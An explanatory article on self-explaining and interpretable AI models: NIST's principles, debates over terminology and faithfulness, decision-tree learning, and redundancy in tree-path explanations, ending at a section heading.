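# Self-explaining AI models: what counts as an explanation built into the model

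## What it means for a model to explain itself

A self-explaining model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which part of the structure or output also serves as an explanation of its results. Most systems with this label are classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier might match a photograph to a bird species, or sort a loan application into "approve" or "refuse". Developers train a classifier by letting an algorithm adjust its internal numbers or rules until its outputs fit a collection of past examples, rather than writing the rules by hand.

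Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its old loans. For each borrower, the bank has three features (income, total existing debt and years in the current job) and a record of whether the loan was good. A new applicant earns 28,000 a year and owes 9,000. The classifier outputs a prediction, "refuse", and the applicant wants to know why.

If the classifier is a small decision tree, a clerk can read the reason for the refusal directly from it. A decision tree is a set of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a final verdict. Here the first test compares the applicant's income with 30,000, and the second compares their debts with 8,000. The applicant's income is below the first threshold and their debts are above the second, which leads to the verdict "refuse". These two comparisons explain the refusal because they produced it. An explanation that consists of parts of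 the model's own computation or output, with no second method added, is a built-in explanation.

If the bank used a neural network, the clerk could not explain a decision by reading the model's weights. The network passes the application through layers of weighted sums, with perhaps many thousands of weights. The bank can instead run a second program. A common choice, LIME, generates applications similar to the real one, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. This gives a post hoc explanation, which means that a separate method produces it after the network has been trained. The simple model might give debts the largest weight, but the network may treat debts differently.

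A request for an explanation of an automated decision reached the EU Court of Justice after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. A summary from a Swiss banking-law centre, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice but need not hand over the algorithm.

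### NIST's definition and its four principles

The most cited official definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into post hoc explanations and "self-interpretable models", which "are themselves the explanations". A self-interpretable model explains both its overall behavior and its individual decisions. If a bank uses a decision tree to assess applicants, for example, the whole tree shows how the bank treats every applicant, and one applicant's route through it shows how the bank reached that decision.

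The same report proposes four principles for any system that its makers intend to be explainable:

1. *Explanation.* The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful.* The people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
3. *Explanation accuracy.* The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process behind it.
4. *Knowledge limits.* The system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when its confidence is high enough.

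The first principle requires very little. Phillips and colleagues call it "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". A bank that attached the sentence "your application did not meet our criteria" to every refusal would satisfy the first principle but do almost nothing to satisfy the others. Intelligibility and accuracy are also separate requirements, since a short, clear reason may be false of the model, and a complete list of a network's weights may be accurate but useless to the applicant.

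Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was right. If the applicant with 9,000 of debts would have repaid every instalment, the bank's tree made the wrong decision, but the two comparisons are still a correct account of how it reached that decision.

Haga and Vickers (2020), commenting for the Institute for Defense Analyses on a draft of the NIST report, doubted that a self-interpretable model meets all four principles. They pointed to a regression (a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results) with thousands of variables, and asked what use its accuracy is if nobody can translate it back into human understanding. They wanted NIST to check each type of self-interpretable model against the four principles. The bank's tree meets three of them. It has an explanation, which is readable because there are only two tests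 and accurate because the tests determine the decision. It fails on knowledge limits because, unless someone adds a separate check, it gives a verdict on every application, including one from a person unlike anybody in the bank's records.

NIST's sorting of particular methods raises a harder problem. Phillips and colleagues list decision trees and regressions as self-interpretable, but class activation maps as post hoc explanations. These maps are coarse heat maps over an image that show how strongly each region supports a class. Yet a textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), describes the networks behind them as very complicated up to the map and linear after it, so the prediction appears to pass through the map much as the loan decision passes through the tests. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) builds classifiers that compute their predictions from such maps and calls these classifiers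 "self-explainable", while still calling the ordinary maps post hoc.

So the same kind of picture carries both labels. In the NIST report, prototypes, which are representative examples of a class, also appear in both categories, and logistic regression can be either a self-interpretable model or a stand-in for an opaque one. The form of an explanation evidently doesn't determine its category. If a tree counts because its prediction runs through the tests, there is a case for counting the maps too. If the maps don't count because nobody can read the layers that come before them, then being on the route to the prediction is not enough, and it is unclear what else qualifies a tree.

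### The dispute over the name

Part of the confusion comes from inconsistent terminology. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable", "explainable-by-design" and "built-in explanations" as names for one idea. It distinguishes explanations that come with the prediction from those that come from a separate explainer. NIST also changed its term from "self-explainable models" in its August 2020 draft, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Global Tech (*AI Standards Update*, 2020), to "self-interpretable" in the final report.

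In a public comment on the draft, Rudin (2020), a computer scientist at Duke University, asked NIST to write "interpretable models" and to "use the correct historical terminology". Rudin also argued that the draft repeated the basic mistake of the literature on "explainable AI", which is to assume that one starts with a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) and then looks for a way to explain it, with interpretable models as an afterthought. On this view, the bank should first find out whether a small decision tree is good enough.

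Rudin also called post hoc stand-ins "approximations" rather than explanations. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin argued that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so it need not depend on race just because the linear model does. This argument removes one ground for the accusation but does not show that COMPAS is unbiased. Similarly, the weight LIME gives to debts may not match how the bank's network uses them.

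Another commenter, Clark (2020) of the company Monitaur, wanted to keep both words. Clark used interpretability for the ability to determine how a model is built and makes its decisions, and explainability for the ability to understand a particular result. Self-explainable models would then be those with "the property of interpretability". The terms are still unsettled. The international standards bodies admit to "a certain terminological inconsistency" at the start of their specification, ISO/IEC (2025), and Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, complain that the field still assumes trees and regressions are explainable instead of applying a consistent test.

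*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) makes a rather different proposal. Unlike Rudin, Elton doubts that interpretable models can replace deep neural networks on complex data, and bases the proposal on how people trust each other. People cannot inspect each other's brains, but they trust each other's reasons if they believe those reasons reflect how the decision was made. A self-explaining system in Elton's sense gives a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each, and has a "warning light" for inputs outside the range where the model is reliable. The bank's network would return something like "refuse, 90 per cent; reason: high debts, 60 per cent", and raise an alert for an applicant unlike those in its records.

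A model's explanation may have nothing to do with its prediction. Elton found this problem in two published networks for judging lung nodules (small growths visible on a scan). Both predict whether a nodule is cancerous and score visual attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness and margin. Their developers offered the attribute scores as explanations of the diagnosis, arguing that the two branches of the network share their early layers. But they gave no evidence that the attributes and the diagnosis were related inside the network, and no weights to show how much each attribute mattered.

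Elton's remedy is a relatedness score. Take the last layer that the two branches share, and call its units L₁ to L_N, the diagnosis D and an attribute A. For each unit, measure its mutual information with the diagnosis, meaning how much knowledge of the one reduces uncertainty about the other. Do the same for the unit and the attribute, then multiply the two and add up over all units:

R(A) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A)

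A high score shows that the diagnosis and the attribute draw on the same units, or at least vary with them, but the diagnosis may not depend on the attribute score. The bank could delete the branch that outputs "high debts" without changing any loan decision. Elton also suggests a cruder check, which is to train a new model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If the new model is less accurate than the original, the original must be using information that the explanation leaves out.

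Elton's system and the bank's tree both fit the broad definition of a built-in explanation, because an output is as much a part of the model as a test in a tree is. But they are very different, and the contents of the ISO/IEC specification place a rationale generated as an auxiliary output under "architecture- and task-driven methods", separately from "inherently interpretable components".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

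*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on programs that process human language, distinguishes the faithfulness of an explanation from its plausibility. Faithfulness, which is what Elton looks for in the lung networks, is the degree to which an explanation correctly states how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. "Your debts are too high for your income" is a plausible explanation for refusing a loan, but it is unfaithful if the network's decision was based on the applicant's postcode.

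Plausible explanations are easy to confuse with faithful ones because a plausible explanation can be useful even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones by looking at the highlights, but the highlights would never show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People can report whether a reason sounds right, but if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

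The March 2025 draft of the international specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. High debts could justify the refusal even if the postcode caused it. The draft accepts either one as the content of an explanation, so it is less strict than Jacovi and Goldberg about whether an explanation must give the actual causes, which is what matters to the applicant.

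An explanation described as built in may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg write that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and that models said to have it should face the same tests as post hoc methods. Their example is attention, the numbers a language model uses to weight the words of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on this. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, repeat the warning and say that many designs considered inherently interpretable have met similar doubts.

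The tests need care, though. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but don't endorse, a common assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains the two models differently must be unfaithful. The bank's tree provides a counterexample. A second tree could compare debts first and income afterwards, and still refuse exactly the same people. Both trees would give a loan to an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 5,000, the first because of the income and the second because of the debts. The explanations differ, but each is faithful to its own tree.

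Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so someone will always find an input on which the two diverge. This holds for LIME's weights, but less clearly for a path through a decision tree, which is part of the reasoning rather than an approximation of it. A built-in explanation can still omit something important, and people can still misinterpret it.

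### Four questions

The label "self-explaining" is therefore little help in judging what an explanation is worth. Four questions are more useful, and the loan decision makes each one concrete.

One test of an explanation is whether it shows part of the computation that produced the prediction. The tree's two comparisons pass this test, but LIME's weights do not. The "high debts" output also fails, because although it is built into the model, it comes from a separate branch of the network that plays no part in the prediction.

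*How much of the prediction does it account for?* The two comparisons account for everything the tree does. But suppose the phone operator in the Austrian case had used a tree with one test, comparing Dun & Bradstreet's assessment with a cut-off. The route through that tree would be complete and exact, but the customer would learn almost nothing from it, because everything of interest happened when the assessment was produced, before the tree was used.

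The words or pictures attached to a part of a model may not describe what that part responds to. For example, a bank's decision tree may test a column headed "years in current job" in which staff entered zero whenever the paperwork was missing. The test then partly sorts people by whether their paperwork was missing, so its name is misleading even though the tree shows the computation accurately.

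One test of an explanation is whether it lets a person predict the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to some quantity inside the model. Phillips and colleagues describe one version, counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input and an output and must predict the new output after a particular change to the input. From the two comparisons, the refused applicant can predict that another ten years in the same job would not change the decision as long as income stays below 30,000 and debts above 8,000. To predict whether paying the debts down to 7,000 would bring an approval, the applicant also has to see the neighbouring branch of the tree.

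## A decision tree read as its own explanation

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 patients after a heart attack. They recorded 19 variables for each patient, such as age and blood pressure, and noted who survived for more than 30 days. Leo Breiman and three co-authors used the records to build a decision tree to identify new patients in danger, and described the method in their book *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984). The tree needs only three facts about a patient, but according to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, it was more accurate than any other known test.

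### One patient, from root to leaf

The three facts are the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) during the first 24 hours in hospital, the patient's age, and whether the patient has sinus tachycardia, a regular but unusually fast heartbeat. Suppose a patient is 70, has a lowest pressure of 110 and has sinus tachycardia. With the thresholds given in TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees*, the documentation of a commercial statistics program, a doctor would work through the tree like this:

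1. The test at the root compares the pressure with 91. The patient's 110 is higher, which leads to the age test.
2. The age test has a threshold of 62.5. The patient is older, which leads to the heartbeat test.
3. The patient has sinus tachycardia, which leads to a leaf with the verdict "high risk". The tree predicts that this patient will not survive 30 days.

The path (pressure above 91, age above 62.5, sinus tachycardia present) is a local explanation, meaning that it covers one prediction. These conditions led to the verdict, but some may not be danger signs. The pressure test, for example, may only have placed the patient in a group where age matters. To see whether each condition raised or lowered the risk, the doctor would need the share of deaths at every step, which the path alone doesn't include.

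The whole tree is a global explanation because it covers every patient. Unlike a single path, it shows that 16 of the 19 variables never affect a verdict, that age matters only for patients whose pressure stayed above 91, and that the heartbeat matters only for those who are also older than 62.5.

Three tests arranged in this way end in four leaves, and each leaf amounts to one rule. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) states that any tree has exactly as many rules as leaves. It also notes an advantage over other rule-based models, where several rules may apply to one case and the program has to combine them by voting. The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so every patient falls under exactly one rule.

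### How the algorithm chooses its tests

The learning algorithm, CART, chose the numbers 91 and 62.5 using the patients' records. It starts with all the patients in one group at the root and tries every question of the form "is this variable at most c?", where c is a value that occurs in the records. With 215 patients and 19 variables, there are at most 4,085 such questions.

For each question, the algorithm measures how mixed the two resulting groups would be. A common measure is the Gini impurity of a group:

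i = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

Here pⱼ is the share of the group that belongs to class j. The impurity is 0 when everyone in the group belongs to the same class. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group is split evenly between them.

Take an invented group of 100 patients, 20 of them at high risk. Its impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. Suppose one question divides them into a group of 30, with 15 at high risk, and a group of 70, with 5 at high risk. The smaller group has an impurity of 0.5 and the larger one about 0.13. Weighted by size, the impurity after the split is:

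0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.13 ≈ 0.24

The question therefore lowers the impurity by about 0.08. CART repeats this calculation for every question, keeps the one that lowers the impurity most, and then searches again within each of the two new groups. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the best split at each step and never revisits an earlier one.

In this example, measuring impurity shows the value of the split, which counting mistakes would miss, even though the aim is to make few mistakes. If the tree calls all 100 patients low risk, it makes 20 mistakes. After the split it still makes 20, with 5 in the larger group and 15 in the smaller one, whichever label the smaller group gets. But the split has produced a group of 70 in which almost everyone is low risk, and a group of 30 that a further question might separate by risk.

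CART keeps splitting the records until every leaf contains only one class. Such a tree usually fits chance patterns in the records, so CART then prunes it. It adds a fixed penalty for each leaf to the tree's error and removes branches that reduce the error by less than the penalty for their extra leaves. To set the penalty, Breiman and colleagues recommended dividing the records into about ten parts and, for each part, growing a tree from the others and testing it on that part.

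The label at a leaf also depends on how the tree's designers weighed the two kinds of error, which the path doesn't show. As the American Mathematical Society explains, Breiman and colleagues treated missing a patient in danger as worse than raising a false alarm, by a ratio of 8 to 3. At that ratio, a leaf is labelled "high risk" whenever more than 3 in 11 of its patients, or about 27 per cent, are in danger. A leaf where 9 patients out of 30 died would get the label even though 21 survived. A doctor could therefore follow the path correctly and still misread "high risk" as "will probably die".

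### Optimal trees with few leaves

Greedy learning can choose a very poor first test for a tree. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. The state of one valve alone doesn't help predict failure, because the machine fails half the time either way. A greedy algorithm therefore gains nothing by testing either valve first, and may start with an irrelevant feature that happens to predict failure slightly better in the records.

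The alternative is to compare whole trees. Algorithms for optimal sparse trees look for the tree with the lowest value of:

share of records misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty added to a tree's score for each leaf. At λ = 0.02, an extra leaf has to prevent more than 2 mistakes per 100 records to improve the score by lowering it. For the 100 patients above, a tree with a single leaf scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. Splitting them into groups of 30 and 70 raises the score to 0.24, because the tree has one more leaf and makes just as many mistakes. But if a second question separated the 15 endangered patients in the smaller group from the 15 safe ones, the three-leaf tree would score 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. An algorithm that stopped after the first split would miss this tree.

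The formula resembles the one CART uses for pruning, but CART can only cut back the tree that greedy learning has grown, while an optimal algorithm considers every tree up to a chosen depth. With 100 yes-or-no features and a depth of 5, the search may involve 200⁵ (320 billion) smaller problems in the worst case. Current algorithms skip many of them by proving that a given first test cannot lead to the best tree, but the search is still slow.

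Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found a way to avoid most of this work. They saw that in near-optimal trees, the tests near the leaves were mostly the ones a greedy algorithm would have chosen. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches all combinations of tests only for the top levels and assumes greedy choices below. After choosing the top levels, it can replace the greedy lower parts with optimal ones.

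In their main experiments, the trees had up to five levels of tests, and SPLIT searched the top two in full. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, it took about 10 seconds, compared with roughly 1,000 for GOSDT, an established optimal algorithm. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, usually took about a second. Leaf counts and errors on new data were about as good as GOSDT's. SPLIT was sometimes slower when λ was so high that only tiny trees were worthwhile, but then every method finished in about a second. Babbar and colleagues also proved that on some datasets, similar to the two-valve example, SPLIT is almost always right while a purely greedy tree does little better than chance.

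"Optimal" here means optimal for the yes-or-no questions the algorithm is given. Someone has to turn age into questions such as "over 62.5?" before the search begins. In their experiments, Babbar and colleagues used a shortcut that keeps only some of the possible thresholds, so a better tree may exist for the original ages.

Richer tests can also reduce the number of leaves a tree needs. *Literati* (2026) builds trees whose tests can do more than compare a feature with one threshold, for instance by checking whether a value lies within a band. On the Avila dataset, such a tree needed 25 leaves to match the accuracy of an ordinary tree with 35, and on the Rice dataset it needed 20 to match one with 40. The comparison used the training data, so it doesn't show how the trees would do on new cases. Each test also takes longer to understand, which offsets part of the benefit of having fewer leaves.

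### Whether a readable tree costs accuracy

Many researchers have assumed that a readable model must be less accurate. Löfström and Johansson write that a "direct trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility" seems inevitable. They describe attempts to reduce this trade-off by training an opaque model and then extracting readable rules from it, but the extraction normally loses some accuracy too.

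In the comments to NIST, Rudin objected that the evidence for the trade-off comes from an unfair comparison. Researchers typically compare CART, an algorithm from 1984, with boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees do better, and the researchers conclude that readable models are less accurate. Rudin wanted them to use modern optimal trees instead of CART, and said that for most datasets decision trees "perform just fine".

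The benefit of the substitution depends on how much accuracy greedy learning loses. Studies cited by Babbar and colleagues found an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps as large as 10 points on some datasets. An optimal tree may well catch up when boosted trees beat CART by one point, but usually not when they beat it by five. Rudin is right that the old comparison is unfair, but correcting it doesn't remove the trade-off everywhere. The SPLIT experiments can't show how often optimal trees match boosted ones, because they compare single trees only with other single trees.

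At least one recent result from outside the usual tables of records supports Rudin's view. In *ReShap* (2026), a readable decision tree played the video game Ms. Pac-Man better than a policy trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. This result covers only one game.

Rudin's comments to NIST distinguish problems with meaningful variables, such as age or debts, from problems like computer vision, which Rudin calls "entirely different". Rudin never claimed that trees would work on photographs. The two kinds of problem differ because a test such as "age above 62.5" means the same for every patient, while "pixel 5,012 is brighter than 0.4" may concern a bird's wing in one photograph and the sky in another. Moving the camera slightly changes the answers to many such pixel tests, even though the bird is the same. For images, Rudin recommends interpretable neural networks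 that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and says that they match the accuracy of black boxes.

Rudin also argues that nobody should accept a black box for a high-stakes decision unless someone has proved that no interpretable model is equally accurate. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because nobody can search every model that a person might find interpretable, even though an algorithm can search all trees of depth five. In practice, it amounts to Rudin's more modest advice to try a small tree first.

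### How large a tree people can read

A decision tree can be too large to serve as its own explanation. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can work through every step from the input to the prediction in a reasonable time. By this standard, no type of model is inherently transparent, and a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

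Lipton also observes that a tree has two sizes, that of the whole tree and that of a single path. If every path in a tree contains 20 tests, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. A clerk can still follow one applicant's path, but nobody can take in the whole tree, so a growing tree stops being a usable global explanation long before its paths stop being usable local ones.

The most detailed measurements of what people manage support this distinction. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, put 98 questions to researchers and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people took part, of whom 52 answered everything. The 11 main trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, so everyone knew the subject. Four kinds of task had right and wrong answers:

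| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Follow the tree to classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% |
| Find which features must change, must stay or don't matter for the animal to reach another given class | 87.7% |
| Discover an unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% |

People were almost perfect at following a path but noticeably worse at working out what would change the result. Data mining experts got 96 per cent of the "what must change" questions right, and students got 83 per cent. On the hardest task, which requires looking over much of the tree, experts scored 89 per cent and students 64 per cent.

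Speed and perceived difficulty depended most on the depth of the leaf a person had to reach, rather than on the size of the whole tree. But when Piltaver and colleagues asked people to rate entire trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Depth made little difference once the number of leaves was fixed. Piltaver and colleagues advise putting the most common cases near the top, where the paths are short. A later study cited by Babbar and colleagues finds deep trees easier to interpret than shallow ones with the same number of leaves, perhaps because many cases in a lopsided tree reach a leaf after only a few splits.

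All of these trees were small, and most respondents had some training in computing. Huysmans and colleagues tested less experienced readers in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, time and confidence. Decision tables, which set out the combinations of conditions in a grid, performed best. So even when a tree is small enough to read, another layout of the same rules may suit a newcomer better.

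More recently, researchers have tried to choose trees by how well people understand them. In the experiments of *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned from trees to recognise cases that called for further cancer tests. The researchers then trained a model to predict how well people would understand a given tree, and used it to pick trees for a second set of experiments on Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Understanding and classification both improved significantly. *ReShap* describes a narrower test, which measures accuracy, speed and trust over four trials as 50 participants use a tree to work out the next move in situations from Ms. Pac-Man. Because the test uses only one tree and one game, it can show whether people can follow that tree but not how large a tree they could follow.

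### Many equally good trees

A dataset usually allows many trees of almost the same quality. Researchers call these trees the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The set contains every tree up to a given depth whose score, which counts both mistakes and leaves, is within a small margin ε of the best possible.

Babbar and colleagues searched for near-optimal trees with an extension of SPLIT. They set λ at 0.02 and the margin at 0.01, so a tree with as many leaves as the best one could make at most one extra mistake per hundred training records. They confirmed 27 such trees for the COMPAS data on reoffending, 370 for the bicycle rentals, 528 for home-equity credit records and 850 for emails labelled as spam or genuine. These counts are minimums because the method only approximates the full set. Some of the trees may be identical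 except for one late test, so the counts don't show how much the trees' reasons differ.

But equally accurate trees can give very different reasons for the same decision. The bank might have two trees with the same number of leaves and the same error rate. The first refuses an applicant because of high debts, while the second doesn't use debts at all and refuses the same applicant because of two late payments. If the bank uses the first tree, "high debts" is the true reason for the refusal, even though the bank could have used the second without losing accuracy. A third tree might have approved the loan. The applicant can't learn about these alternatives from the path, because it shows only how one tree reached its decision.

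Rashomon sets also make it harder to infer from a single tree which variables matter. A tree can omit a variable simply because another one carries much the same information. The American Mathematical Society takes the three questions in the heart-attack tree as a sign that these factors, out of all 19, play an important part in survival. They may, but another tree, equally accurate on those 215 patients, might have used different ones. A safer method is to measure how much each variable matters across the whole set of good trees. For the credit records, the SPLIT extension cut the computing time for this from about an hour and a half to under six minutes, with nearly the same results.

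### The four questions applied to trees

Like the bank's two comparisons, the path through the heart-attack tree is part of the computation and accounts for the whole prediction, so a small tree is a useful standard for judging other models that are supposed to explain themselves. A path can also include tests that the prediction didn't need. The path doesn't explain the tree itself, because the thresholds, the penalty for missing a patient and the choice of this tree over other candidates all came from earlier steps.

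Whether the names are accurate depends on the people who collected the data. "Lowest pressure in the first 24 hours" sounds like a fact about the patient, but it also depends on how often the nurses measure, because they are more likely to catch a low reading if they measure more often. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents clearly preferred trees with meaningful labels to trees with random ones, but a familiar label can hide a problem in the data, as "years in current job" did at the bank.

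A person who can see the whole tree can work out exactly how a change to the input would change the verdict. Without tachycardia, for example, the 70-year-old would be classified as "not high risk". This only predicts the tree's output. A drug that slowed the patient's heart would change the answer to the third test, but it might not improve the patient's chance of surviving the month.

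## Decision-tree paths that say more than they need to

The bank's two-test tree approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 and everyone whose debts are 8,000 or less. Let x₁ be 1 for an applicant who earns enough, and x₂ be 1 for an applicant whose debts are low enough. The tree then computes "x₁ or x₂". Suppose an applicant earns 28,000 and owes 5,000, so that x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The tree tests income first, so the path to approval has two conditions, an income below 30,000 and debts of 8,000 or less. But the income condition is unnecessary, because x₂ = 1 is enough for approval at any income.

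A test on a path is redundant if the other tests on the path guarantee the same prediction. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) showed that such tests are common, even in trees built to be as small as possible.

The heart-attack tree also has paths with redundant tests. The 70-year-old patient's path consisted of a pressure above 91, an age above 62.5 and sinus tachycardia. A pressure of 91 or lower leads straight to "high risk", so age and heartbeat are enough to give this patient the same verdict. A doctor who read the path as a list of danger signs would count the healthier blood pressure among them. On the path for older patients without tachycardia, the age test is redundant. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a redundant test, which matches the count by Izza and colleagues.

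### Five tests where two are enough

Their main example is a tree for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It comes from OSDT, a predecessor of the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT. The tree predicts from a finished board whether X has won, and each test checks whether X holds a particular square: the centre (x₁), top left (x₂), bottom right (x₃), bottom left (x₄) or top right (x₅). It works as follows:

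- If X holds the centre, the verdict is "win".
- If X holds the top left but not the centre, the tree tests the bottom left. Holding it means "win". Otherwise the top right decides.
- If X holds neither the centre nor the top left, the tree tests the bottom right. Without it, the verdict is "no win". With it, the tree tests the bottom left, which again means "win" if X holds it. Otherwise the top right decides.

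The input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) is a board on which X holds the two right-hand corners and none of the other three squares. It meets all five conditions on the path to "win". Three of those conditions require that X not hold a particular square, which is an odd reason to predict that X has won.

To check whether the two corners are enough, keep x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1 and try every combination of the other three squares:

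| Centre (x₁) | Top left (x₂) | Bottom left (x₄) | Tests on the path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | win |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | win |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | win |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | win |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | win |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | win |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | win |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | win |

Three of the five tests are redundant because their results never change the verdict. The two corners guarantee the tree's verdict but not a real win, because O may hold the square between them. The tree is right about 83 per cent of the time.

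### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

The check in the table is an instance of a general definition. Let κ be the function that a classifier computes, v the input and c = κ(v) the prediction. A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction if:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

A sufficient explanation, which logicians call an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one is removed. It explains why the model made a particular prediction.

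A contrastive explanation answers "why not another prediction?" It is a set Y of features for which:

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Again, Y must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it has the same property. A follow-up paper, *No silver bullet* (2023), points out that on the board with the two right-hand corners, {x₃, x₅} is the only sufficient explanation, and {x₃} and {x₅} are the only contrastive ones. X needs both corners for the verdict, and losing either one reverses it.

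When X holds all four corners but not the centre, X must lose both corners on one diagonal to reverse the verdict. So there are two contrastive explanations, {x₂, x₃} and {x₄, x₅}, and four sufficient explanations, each made up of one corner from each diagonal. In general, every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If two shared none, somebody could change the contrastive features while keeping all the sufficient ones, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same.

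One input can have several sufficient explanations, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) construct a tree in which one feature from each of r pairs, plus one further feature, is enough to explain a certain input. That input has at least 2ʳ sufficient explanations, while the tree has 6r + 3 nodes. Sufficient explanations for the same input can also differ in length. *ExplAIner* (2026), which develops a language for querying classifiers, uses trees in which one input has exactly two sufficient explanations of different sizes. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every tree.

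### Dropping one test at a time

Finding one sufficient explanation, without insisting on the shortest, is easy. Trying every combination, as in the table, would take too long on a large tree, because each extra feature doubles the number of rows. Izza and colleagues walk through the tree instead:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Remove one condition.
3. Walk down from the root. Where a test concerns a feature whose condition remains, follow only the branches that fit it. At every other test, follow all the branches.
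4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different verdict, put the condition back. If every leaf has the same verdict, leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next condition, until each has had its turn.

On the board with the two right-hand corners, removing the condition on the centre opens one new branch, which leads to "win", so that condition can be dropped. Also removing the top left opens a branch that ends at "win" because X holds the top right. Removing the bottom right opens a branch that can reach "no win", so that condition is restored. The bottom left can be dropped, but the top right must stay, which leaves {x₃, x₅}.

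Each condition needs to be checked only once because adding facts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. A condition that was necessary when more of the others were in place is therefore still necessary when fewer remain. The procedure needs at most one walk through the tree for each feature on the path, so its running time is polynomial, growing roughly with the number of nodes times the number of features. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) gives the same test in another form. It fixes the chosen features at their values, removes the branches that no longer apply, and checks whether all the remaining leaves have the same class.

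The procedure removes whole features but does not loosen thresholds. Izza and colleagues show this with a published tree for predicting reoffending. The tree predicts "yes" for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The procedure correctly removes the juvenile record, which made no difference, and leaves "two or three prior offences, aged 25 or under". But the tree also predicts "yes" for people of that age with more than three prior offences, so the upper limit has no effect and "two or more" would have been enough.

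### How common redundant paths are

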